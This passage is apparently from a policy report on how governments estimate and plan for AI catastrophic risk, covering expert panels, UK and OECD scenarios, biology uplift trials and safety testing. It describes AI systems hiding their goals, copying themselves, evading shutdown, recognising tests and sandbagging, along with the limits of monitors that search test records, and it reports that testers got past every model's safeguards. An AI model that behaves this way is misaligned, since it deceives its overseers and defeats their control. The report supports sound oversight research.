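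The other panel was smaller and did not estimate the likelihood of catastrophe. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 US-based experts to evaluate 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds. The participants considered the desirability and feasibility of most measures uncertain, and they became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They saw most promise in rewards for finding and disclosing risks and in voluntary safety standards, and least in mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions.

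An official has reason to be careful with that ranking. Participants thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years, so they may have ranked a measure low because they expected Congress to reject it, even if it would reduce the danger. The judgements also date from January and February 2025, more than a year before RAND published them, and politics can change a lot in that time. There were only 24 participants, all from one country, so inviting a few different people might have changed the order.

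Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the larger study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the analysis. RAND names no sponsor in its online summary of the smaller study. No government appears to have used either study's results in an official assessment so far. The two panels are not entirely separate, because Elie Alhajjar co-wrote RAND's study and is among the many experts who co-signed the larger paper.

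### Putting probabilities into words

Many readers of an assessment will remember a phrase better than a percentage, and people attach very different numbers to a word such as "unlikely". Calibrated wording deals with this by giving each phrase a fixed range. British intelligence analysts use a list called the probability yardstick, which officials also apply to the malicious risks in the register. In the version that the UK Government printed in 2025, it runs as follows:

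| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 5–25% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic probability | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The yardstick suits questions such as whether a foreign army will move this month, where the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. It is less useful for rare catastrophes. "Remote chance" covers the three lowest bands in the register, so it would describe the estimates of four of the five experts in the earlier example, even though one of those estimates is 30 times as high as another. The fifth expert's estimate of 10% would be "highly unlikely". Someone who read only these phrases might conclude that the experts roughly agreed.

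The labels can also conflict. In its 2026 guide, the UK Government calls the 5–25% likelihood of a pandemic "high", meaning high for this register, but the same range is "highly unlikely" on the yardstick. Both labels follow an official scale, and a minister who heard only one could misjudge how worried to be.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses two scales. Its likelihood scale runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (a probability of at most 1%) to "virtually certain" (at least 99%). Its confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, which authors choose based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree about it. When authors give a likelihood without a confidence level, readers can assume that confidence is high or very high.

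Rating likelihood and confidence separately would be useful for AI risks. An assessor could write that a loss of control over AI within five years is very unlikely, but that confidence in this estimate is low because experts disagree about the mechanism. On a single scale, that finding would look the same as a well-supported estimate that an asteroid impact is very unlikely.

AI assessments have only partly adopted these practices. In their general chapter, Willis and colleagues use high, medium and low confidence to rate how well scientists understand the steps from a disaster to the collapse of civilisation. They call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain", a term on neither of the climate panel's scales. The British yardstick covers AI-assisted attacks, because those are malicious risks, but not AI itself, which officials count as a chronic risk. Bengio and colleagues call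 several futures for AI progress "plausible", another term with no fixed range, so one reader may take it to mean 5% and another 50%.

### Whether to give a probability at all

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan (not the Narayanan who co-led RAND's assessment) and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is no credible way to estimate the probability of human extinction by AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, but no set of past events is similar enough to this one. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, but no comparable theory predicts how AI would develop and what people would do with it. That leaves personal judgement, and they think governments should not base policy on judgements that nobody can check.

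The usual way to check forecasters is to test whether they are well calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance happen. This test requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and there are none for extinction. A forecaster with a good record on elections or wars may not be good at forecasting extinction. Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score even when the outcomes are known. If an event's true chance is 0.01%, it will almost always fail to happen, so the outcome will rarely show whether a forecast of 1% or 0.01% was more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that the risk is zero, but they recommend that governments favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates, including very low ones.

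Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for extinction and weaker for smaller disasters. Analysts have records of cyberattacks on power grids and of terrorist groups that tried to make biological weapons. These records are imperfect guides to attacks with AI, but forecasters can use them as a starting point. Loss of control has no such record, so it is closer to the extinction case.

Those who defend the use of probabilities reply that officials can't avoid them. A government that funds or rejects a safeguard acts as though the risk were above or below some level, even if nobody writes that level down. Suppose a safeguard costs £100 million and would halve the chance, *p*, of an attack that would do £100 billion of damage. The expected saving is *p* × £50 billion, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 0.2%. A minister who rejects the safeguard as poor value is therefore acting as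 if the chance were below 0.2%, and it seems better to state that belief so that others can challenge it.

The calculation can also show that experts who disagree about the likelihood would make the same decision. Four of the five experts in the earlier example gave estimates ranging from 0.3% to 10%, but all four would support the safeguard because their estimates are above the break-even point of 0.2%. If the safeguard cost £1 billion, the break-even point would rise to 2%, and only two of them would still support it. Officials would then need to know which experts to believe, whereas at the lower cost they would have little need for a precise estimate.

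The reply is limited because ministers may reject a safeguard for reasons that imply little about the probability, such as doubting that it works, expecting a better one next year or lacking the legal power to impose it. Even when cost is the only reason, the arithmetic shows what a minister has assumed without giving evidence that the assumption is right. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this and still say that nobody knows whether the chance of extinction is above or below the threshold.

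## Using scenarios in place of probabilities

When officials cannot justify a probability, they can still describe several possible futures and check how well a policy would work in each. Each scenario in the National Risk Register is a single event, such as the attack on a water company, and is given a likelihood. For long-term AI policy, British officials and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, have written scenarios of how AI as a whole might develop by 2030, without giving likelihoods.

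### The method behind the *Chronic Risks Analysis*

The usual estimates of likelihood and impact suit systemic, long-term problems poorly, so the UK Government used three steps instead in its analysis of chronic risks. First, officials gathered published evidence and asked experts in government and universities to challenge it, mainly to describe the current state of each risk. They then explored possible futures, using existing government scenarios where they could and holding workshops where there were none. Finally, in an exercise called impact mapping, they identified which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another, and combined some of them into harder cases for policymakers. This last step still required officials to judge likelihood, but they did not have to express it as a number.

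The analysis includes an exercise that businesses and public bodies can run themselves. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random to limit the effect of its preconceptions, and writes short stories about how they might combine. In the sample story, AI-designed ransomware makes cyber attacks worse and firms try to hire more defenders, but too few people have the skills. The group keeps its most challenging story, follows the consequences for up to 20 years and chooses three measures to work on. This produces a list of actions, but because the group picked the story for what it could learn and not for how likely it was, it has no basis for deciding how much those actions are worth.

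### The British AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science and long-term trends, wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023 for the Bletchley summit and published them in April 2025. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) starts from five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter greatly to the future of AI and could turn out very differently. They are the capability of AI systems, who owns and can access them, their safety, how widely people use them, and relations between countries.

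The team defined two extreme outcomes for each of the five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It checked every outcome against every other, discarded the combinations that were implausible or incoherent, and kept 13. Experts then voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting. Because they did not vote on likelihood, a scenario's inclusion is no evidence of its probability. The team also assumed that the UK government would introduce no new policies, so that departments could add a policy to each scenario and see what changed.

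In June 2026, the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, an update written with the AI Security Institute and DSIT. *AI Scenarios 2030* uses the same method as before, with new evidence and rewritten narratives. It makes job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI.

| 2026 scenario | Closest scenario in the first set | AI capability by 2030 | Security by 2030 |
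|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Defences generally keep pace with attackers |
| Open Frontier | AI Wild West | The same, but freely downloadable models nearly match the best | Attackers generally outpace defences, and some systems escape control |
| Augmented Growth | None | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Systems generally behave as intended, and defences stop most large-scale threats |
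| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | The same, with far more automation of jobs | Systems are generally safe, but serious misuse continues |
| Take-Off | AI on a Knife Edge, with parts of Unpredictable Advanced AI | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The leading system hides its goals and controls critical systems |

The first team deliberately left out largely benign futures. The second added Augmented Growth to balance the picture of risks and opportunities. It also merged two dangerous scenarios into Take-Off and cut the safety score from 4 to 1 on a five-point scale, which made the worst future in the set worse. The number of good and bad futures in each set was a design choice, and the Government Office for Science placed estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its work. Readers therefore can't infer that Take-Off has a 20% chance because it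 is one of five scenarios.

The British government's risk register appears to have no entry for loss of control of AI, but the government has published scenarios that describe it. In Take-Off, the leading system picks up goals during training that its operators do not notice. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but people dismiss the warning because they are in an arms race. In Open Frontier, AI progress slows, but operators still occasionally lose control of less powerful systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. Neither scenario includes the casualty figures or duration that an emergency planner would need.

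The office reports that departments have used its scenarios to test policies. In the case it describes in detail, the Department of Health and Social Care assumed that advanced AI would exist, because it thought the important question was how the health system would deploy and govern it. The department used only three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. Staff compared the scenarios' effects on patients, workers and equity, then interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI specialists to check whether the scenarios were credible.

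The case study names no policy that the department changed as a result. Leaving out the two slower futures also made it easier to miss plans that would fail if AI progress slowed. For example, a hospital staffing plan that depended on AI to do much of the work could pass in all three remaining scenarios.

### The OECD's four scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four rates of progress. According to a note on the OECD's web page *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also describes futures ranging from a halt in progress to a dramatic acceleration.

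The paper's illustrative figures use the length of task that AI can complete at least half the time, measured by how long it takes a human expert. The table's last column matches each scenario with the British scenarios closest to it in capability.

| OECD scenario | Assumption about task length | Software task AI can complete in mid-2030 | Closest British scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at twice the 2025 figure | 4 hours | None |
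| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Progress continues | Doubles at the current rate | 24 days | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | Over a month | Take-Off |

The British set has no equivalent of the OECD's first scenario, because even its lowest capability score means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The OECD set covers little besides capability. In the British set, Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier scores 2, because dangerous models are easier to obtain and harder to monitor in Open Frontier. A minister who read only the OECD paper could easily assume that slower progress would make the country safe.

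Hamish Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, whose expectations for 2030 fell within the second and third scenarios. All nine thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities and conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios. The agreement between the OECD and British sets is weaker support than it seems, because Hobbs, the paper's lead author, was among the experts who advised on or reviewed the British update. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, was one of the nine interviewees.

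### From scenarios to a decision

Suppose a government is choosing between doing nothing, requiring AI companies to report dangerous capabilities, and limiting where they may deploy their most capable systems. The invented losses below are in billions of pounds and include the cost of the policy and the harm that still occurs.

| Policy | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Largest regret | Expected loss |
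|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 14 |
| Reporting duty | 2 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 8.4 |
| Deployment limits | 15 | 12 | 20 | 15 | 14.9 |

One way to choose a policy without probabilities is to minimise the largest regret, a rule known as minimax regret. The regret of a policy in a scenario is its loss minus the smallest loss that any of the options would have produced there. Under fast progress, the smallest loss is 20, with deployment limits, so having no policy has a regret of 80 and the reporting duty a regret of 30. Deployment limits have their largest regret under slow progress, where their loss is 15 more than with no policy. This is the lowest maximum regret of the three options, so deployment limits are the choice under this rule.

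Now suppose officials are willing to give slow, steady and fast progress weights of 70%, 20% and 10%. The expected loss from the reporting duty is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 50, or 8.4. The expected loss is 14 from doing nothing and 14.9 from deployment limits, so the reporting duty is now the best choice and the limits are the worst.

Both calculations use the same scenarios and losses, so officials have to justify their choice of rule as well as the scenarios. With minimax regret, they don't have to defend weights that nobody can check, but a remote possibility has as much influence as a likely one. Expected loss accounts for likelihood, but that brings back the problem of estimating it.

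A rough estimate may be enough, as with the £100 million safeguard in the earlier example. If the weight on steady progress stays at 20%, the reporting duty has the lowest expected loss until the weight on fast progress reaches about 25%.

Such weights also require scenarios that do not overlap and together cover every possibility. The British scenarios overlap, and the OECD's leave some possibilities out. Officials would have to revise either set before assigning percentages that add up to 100.

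### "No-regrets" measures

Officials can avoid some of these arguments by looking for "no-regrets" measures, which are worth taking whatever happens. The Government Office for Science used the more cautious term "low regret" in its first set of scenarios and named three areas for action: reducing bias in AI models, teaching people to use AI safely, and strengthening international collaboration.

In the invented example, the reporting duty is a low-regret measure compared with doing nothing. It increases losses by 2 under slow progress, but reduces them by 10 under steady progress and 50 under fast progress. Under fast progress, however, the government would still lose 30 more than with deployment limits. A government could therefore adopt every low-regret measure on its list and remain badly prepared for the worst scenario. For example, training people to use AI well would do little about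 the system in Take-Off that hides its goals.

The 2026 guidance has a similar weakness. It tells officials they might prioritize actions that help in more than one scenario. A plan for shutting down an AI system that resisted its operators might be needed in only one or two of the five scenarios, so it could rank low even if it mattered more than any other action in those scenarios.

### What scenarios cannot do

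Departments can ignore scenarios. The British sets carry a label that they are not statements of policy, and the Government Office for Science calls their use as a shared baseline across government an "ambition".

Scenario writers can also leave out the case that matters most. None of the five British narratives includes an AI catastrophe by 2030. The Take-Off narrative includes devastating harms, which could extend to an existential threat, only as possibilities in a short outlook to 2040. Such an omission can change a decision. If the fast scenario is removed from the invented example, the largest regrets are 10 for no policy, 2 for the reporting duty and 15 for deployment limits, so minimax regret selects the reporting duty. If officials instead leave out slow progress, as the health department did, and keep steady progress twice as likely as fast progress, both rules select deployment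 limits.

The British guidance partly addresses this problem with a separate exercise on unexpected shocks. Officials ask, for example, what would happen if a safety check they relied on failed because nobody could test a general-purpose system in all its uses. The exercise helps only if a participant thinks of the relevant shock.

Scenarios are also hard to prove wrong. The British team expects the real future to contain elements of all five scenarios, and almost any outcome would fit that description. Numbers make a scenario easier to test. In the OECD's scenario where progress stalls, AI can complete a four-hour software task in mid-2030. But the Government Office for Science cites a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. The scenario's figure for software was therefore out of date when it was published,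 though progress could still stall at a higher level.

The British team defends using scenarios partly by arguing that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data". Officials who took this literally might never commission studies that could answer some questions, such as how much uplift a current model gives.

### Warning signs and actions

No official scenario set appears to list warning signs or specific actions for each of its futures. The British guidance tells users to ask how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would need to measure, but it does not answer these questions. The low-regret areas in the first set apply to all its scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues end by advising policymakers to consider the full range of futures, but do not say what to do if one of them begins to emerge.

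Officials could turn the OECD's figures into warning signs fairly easily. They could decide now that if AI completes 24-day software tasks by the end of 2027, well ahead of the date in the "progress continues" scenario, they will draft deployment limits within three months. They would still have to defend the choice of measure, since software tasks are only indirect evidence about weapons or loss of control. But a department that had agreed on the sign in advance would at least know what to watch for and how to respond.

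## What safety tests show, and what "cannot rule out" means

Officials can test only the AI systems that already exist. These tests measure what a model, or a person using it, can do in a controlled setting, but ministers want to know how likely a disaster is. To estimate that likelihood from test results, an assessor needs evidence that the model can do a particular task, that the task matters in a real attack, that a real person could use the help, and that other barriers would not stop that person anyway. Biological misuse is a useful example because researchers have tried to test several of these steps, though there is less evidence for each successive step.

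### From a test result to a claim about risk

Tests provide good evidence that models can do relevant tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of government tests on more than 30 systems, the newest from October 2025. The institute wrote over 280 open-ended biology questions and gave them to experts, most with doctorates, who scored 38%. The best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. On questions about troubleshooting biology experiments, the experts scored 44% and the best models over 80%. Other AI models mark the troubleshooting answers, and the institute is still working on how to check their marking. Models did worse when they had to combine several steps. For example, they could find the pieces of a DNA design in online databases but struggled to put them together in the right order.

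It is harder to show that the tasks matter in a real attack. Bengio and colleagues explain that a realistic study of weapons development could break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and that publishing it could help an attacker. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also classify much of the relevant data, especially on what states do with AI. Outside scientists can't easily check how closely a substitute resembles the real task, and officials who can may not be free to publish what they find.

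Uplift studies test whether a real person could use an AI model's help. In one by the UK AI Security Institute, the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recreating a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used leading models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's news story *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the chance of success rose by a smaller factor. If 20% of the internet group had written a workable plan, the ratio would imply that 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the rate. If 50% of the internet group had succeeded, it would imply 82% of the AI group, less than twice the rate. The institute does not give the two success rates alongside the ratio.

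Writing a plan is also much easier than carrying it out. The institute reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers, and the link between use and success may exist because the most determined participants asked the most questions.

The last step concerns everything else an attacker would need. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think a novice would still find it very difficult to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures. Testing the model can't settle this, because the answer depends on how well suppliers check their customers and how good the police are at noticing attempts. Even if it could, assessors would still have to estimate how many people would try.

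### The biology trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests.

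Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the result by how many people finished three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished all three. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The most notable difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The researchers split the work into 22 steps, and on 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step.

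Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a person 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is that AI helps a little, but the interval ranges from making success about a quarter less likely to making it more than two and a half times as likely. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

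The trial was small for what it was testing. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and about 150 people would have been enough to detect a gap that wide. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they had assumed. The table shows the chance that a trial of this size would produce a statistically significant result if AI did help.

| True completion rate with AI | Compared with 6.6% on the internet alone | Chance of detecting the difference |
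|---|---|---|
| 12% | Nearly double | 36% |
| 17% | 2.7 times | 73% |
| About 20% | Three times | 80% |

The first two rows convert Hong and colleagues' figures from odds into percentages, and the last row is a standard approximation. If AI had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished, a trial like this would have missed the effect almost two times in three. Researchers would need around 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from such a low starting rate.

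Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. That describes what happened in the trial, but the main result does not rule out a substantial increase. They acknowledge that low completion rates limited what they could learn.

The trial is also an imperfect guide to a real attack and could overstate or understate the risk. Participants were given a laboratory and materials, and they worked on simplified, separate tasks, so even those who finished had not shown that they could complete a whole project alone. But they had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model, so a more practised user might get more help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

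The trial's models are also out of date as of late 2026, because developers have replaced them with more capable ones. Participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

### "No evidence of harm" and "evidence of no harm"

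An official who read the trial's main result could report "no evidence" that AI helps novices make a virus. That phrase is accurate whether careful tests found nothing or nobody has run any. "Evidence of no harm" is a stronger claim that requires a test that would probably have detected the harm if it existed.

The biology trial provides a little evidence of this stronger kind. Of the nine people who finished the core tasks, four were in the AI group. That exact split would come up about 25% of the time if AI made no difference, and about 11% of the time if AI doubled the odds of finishing. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 30%, which is still far from zero.

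"Harm cannot be ruled out" is the weakest of the three claims because it means only that the evidence leaves some chance of harm. It is accurate whether that chance is 30% or one in a million. It would still be accurate after a trial with 5,000 participants, because a larger trial narrows the range of plausible effects without proving that the effect is exactly zero.

Assessors can make "cannot rule out" more useful to ministers by stating how large a harm they mean. After this trial, they could write that they cannot rule out that mid-2025 models doubled the number of novices who finish, but can rule out a tenfold increase in the same conditions.

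### The 2023 statement on existential risk

The British government published *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) a week before the Bletchley summit. In the report's summary, the Government Office for Science wrote that "there is insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI if it is "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled", and added that many experts see this as "highly unlikely".

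Paragraph 86 of the main text repeats the summary's claim but leaves out "misused", so it covers AI systems that have the wrong goals or that people fail to control, but not a person who deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe. The summary's broader claim covers both cases, which need different evidence and safeguards. According to paragraph 87, many experts give the risk a "very low likelihood" and see few plausible routes to it.

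The headline of City AM's news story *No10* attributed the statement to the prime minister's office, although the annex is labelled "Not a statement of government policy". The story also attributed the "highly unlikely" view to experts in the Government Office for Science, but the office was describing what many experts believed.

The office had consulted more than 50 experts and read the published research, but no test could have measured the risk directly. Its statement that the evidence was insufficient would have been accurate whether those experts thought the danger was large or tiny. A reader learns more from "highly unlikely", although one person may take it to mean a one-in-ten chance and another one in a thousand.

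Officials had said that an existential threat could not be excluded, and the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, which the annex accompanied, concluded that more research was necessary.

### How developers reversed the burden of proof

AI companies responded to a similar doubt in 2025 by adding safeguards, and Bengio and colleagues describe three cases. OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and called this a precaution because it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Anthropic's tests had not shown that the model crossed the company's danger threshold, but the company could not rule out that further testing would. Google DeepMind added protections when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning for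 chemical and biological risk. The new safeguards included filters that check users' requests and the models' answers for weapons-related material.

Usually, someone who wants to restrict a product has to show that it is dangerous. These companies reversed that burden of proof by adding filters because they could not show that the filters were unnecessary. The reversal was only partial, because they released the models despite the same doubt.

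Treating the two decisions differently makes sense if the drawbacks of filters are small compared with the harm they might prevent. As with the £100 million safeguard in the earlier example, even a small chance of a very large loss can justify a modest expense. A filter that blocks an attacker can also block a scientist working on a vaccine. Unlike an epidemic, though, a filter is reversible, because a company can loosen it if later evidence shows that it is unnecessary.

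"Cannot rule out" was also more informative here than in the 2023 statement, because the companies had set out in advance which abilities would worry them and how they would respond. On its own, the phrase would justify restrictions on almost anything, including search engines and biology textbooks. Anthropic had not applied its stricter protections to earlier models, so its doubt about Claude Opus 4 reflected something new about that model and not just the general impossibility of proving safety.

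One weakness of this approach is that each company chose its own threshold, ran or arranged the tests and decided what the results meant, so a company in a hurry could decide that it had ruled out the danger. Another is that a safeguard may be very hard to remove. The biology trial included Claude Opus 4, and eight weeks of laboratory work did not rule out a doubling. A trial with 500 people might do so, but developers would probably have released better models before its results came out. A company that waited for such proof might keep its filters indefinitely, even if the danger was small.

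Safeguards also need testing. The UK AI Security Institute got past the safeguards of every system it examined. Getting answers to biological misuse requests took 10 minutes of expert work on one leading model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Safeguards improved much more slowly against other kinds of dangerous request. They also improved more slowly in models that anyone can download, because users can strip them out.

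The institute cites outside estimates from 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held, safeguards on the leading closed models would delay widespread access to a dangerous ability by less than a year. The delay could still be worthwhile if governments used the time, for example to improve checks on people who order synthetic DNA.

### The evaluation gap

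Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how useful or dangerous it is in practice. Tests can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, so officials can't correct for the gap by adjusting every result in the same direction.

The biology trial suggests one way that tests can overstate how much an AI model helps novices. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts on a test about virology laboratory problems, according to Bengio and colleagues. Participants in the trial's AI group could use o3, yet they finished the core tasks no more often than the internet group. Hong and colleagues suggest that a question written by an expert already contains the right technical details, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA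 sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from written instructions.

The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests show errors in both directions. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of tasks suited to an apprentice, and by late 2025 the best completed 50% on average. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete at least one of its expert tasks, which normally require more than ten years of experience. It estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, or faster.

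Models did less well in the institute's simulated attack on a computer network, which has nine stages. The institute published results for the first three. Models increasingly completed the easiest of these but seldom the other two, even though the institute tested each stage separately.

A calculation shows why officials should not take too much comfort from this. Suppose an attack requires nine steps in a row, and a model's chance of success at each step is independent of the others. At 50% per step, the model would complete the whole attack about once in 500 attempts. At 90% per step, it would complete it 39% of the time. Steady improvement on single tasks can therefore have little effect on the rate of complete attacks for a while, then increase it sharply. Real steps are not independent, so the numbers are only illustrative.

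The same cyber tests show how easily testers can underestimate a model. The institute spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools it gave to a leading model, without changing the model, and the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improvements also let it reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text processing it had needed before. Attackers with more time might do better. Bengio and colleagues mention reports that outside groups found greater cyber abilities in some models than pre-release tests had shown.

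The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) is meant to show what AI systems "can and cannot currently do". Tests are much better at showing what a model can do than what it cannot. One success is enough to show an ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester used the wrong instructions or stopped too early. The institute warns in an appendix to the full report that it may underestimate the most that models can do.

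Outsiders have limited means to check the UK AI Security Institute's results. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The public report does not name the models and leaves out the details of the most dangerous tests to prevent misuse. That is sensible, but it means readers have to trust the institute's judgement about whether a task resembles a real attack.

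For loss of control, an assessor also has to ask whether a model would try to do something dangerous without being told to. The institute tests some of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. On 11 simplified tasks, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by the summer of 2025. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running. By December 2025, the institute had no evidence of a model spontaneously attempting to copy itself. A score on these tasks is evidence about ability, but a model with a high score might never try to copy itself.

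Testing gets even harder if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. In 2023, the UK government listed this as an ability that future systems might have, and in one of its scenarios for 2030, evaluators could not tell whether an AI system was hiding something from them. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests.

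A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can do this when told to. To find out whether they also do it unprompted, the UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that a model intended to underperform. It found none, although in a few cases a model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently.

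If the monitor caught every case and the records were typical, finding none in 2,700 would mean that sandbagging probably occurred in fewer than 1 in 900 tests. If it caught only one case in ten, that limit would rise to about 1 in 90. But the monitor relied on what models wrote down as they worked, so the search sets no limit for a model that never wrote down its intention. The institute acknowledges that models may have been sandbagging in ways it could not detect.

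## How findings are revised when AI changes

A test result describes the models that existed when researchers ran the test. Ministers may keep relying on it long after developers have replaced those models, because some official assessments come out years apart. The American law on global catastrophic risks requires a new assessment every ten years. British officials plan one Chronic Risks Analysis per Parliament. The International AI Safety Report appears about once a year, and the UN panel must also report yearly.

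### How far AI can move between editions

METR, the testing organisation, defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task that the model completes half the time. Bengio and colleagues report that the time horizon has doubled every seven months on average since 2019, and the UN panel's range for the doubling time goes as low as four months. The table shows how much task length would grow between editions at each rate.

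| Assessment | Time between editions | Growth if task length doubles every seven months | Growth if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| Chronic Risks Analysis | Up to 4 years | About 116 times | About 4,100 times |
| US catastrophic risk assessment | 10 years | About 145,000 times | About 1 billion times |

The bottom row extrapolates the trend and is not a forecast. The OECD's scenarios put the 2025 figure at about two hours, and 145,000 times that is about 145 years of full-time work for one person. The trend will probably break long before then. Even so, a measurement from 2024 is of little use to an American official assessing the AI of the early 2030s. RAND covered supervolcanoes and AI in the same document, but a ten-year cycle suits supervolcanoes much better than AI.

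The UK Government calls its Chronic Risks Analysis "a snapshot in time" and does not promise to keep its view of every risk up to date.

Even a yearly report relies on evidence more than a year old by the time it is replaced. Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025 for their February 2026 edition. If the next edition comes out in February 2027, a minister who consults the current one in January 2027 will rely on evidence at least 13 months old. Over that time, task length would grow by a factor of 3.6 at the slower rate and 9.5 at the faster one. The research itself is older still, since scientists need months to run a study and write it up.

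To shorten the wait between full reports, the report's team published two shorter Key Updates, one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November. These helped readers that autumn, but readers in the summer of 2025 had nothing newer than the first full report, published in January.

The pace of AI progress can change between editions. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute found that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026 and that the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. Over a year's delay, task length would grow 2.8 times if it doubled every eight months and 5.3 times if it doubled every five.

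More frequent publication would only partly help, because models can become too capable for existing tests to measure reliably. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Assessors who wanted a precise figure for a stronger model would have had to wait for harder tests.

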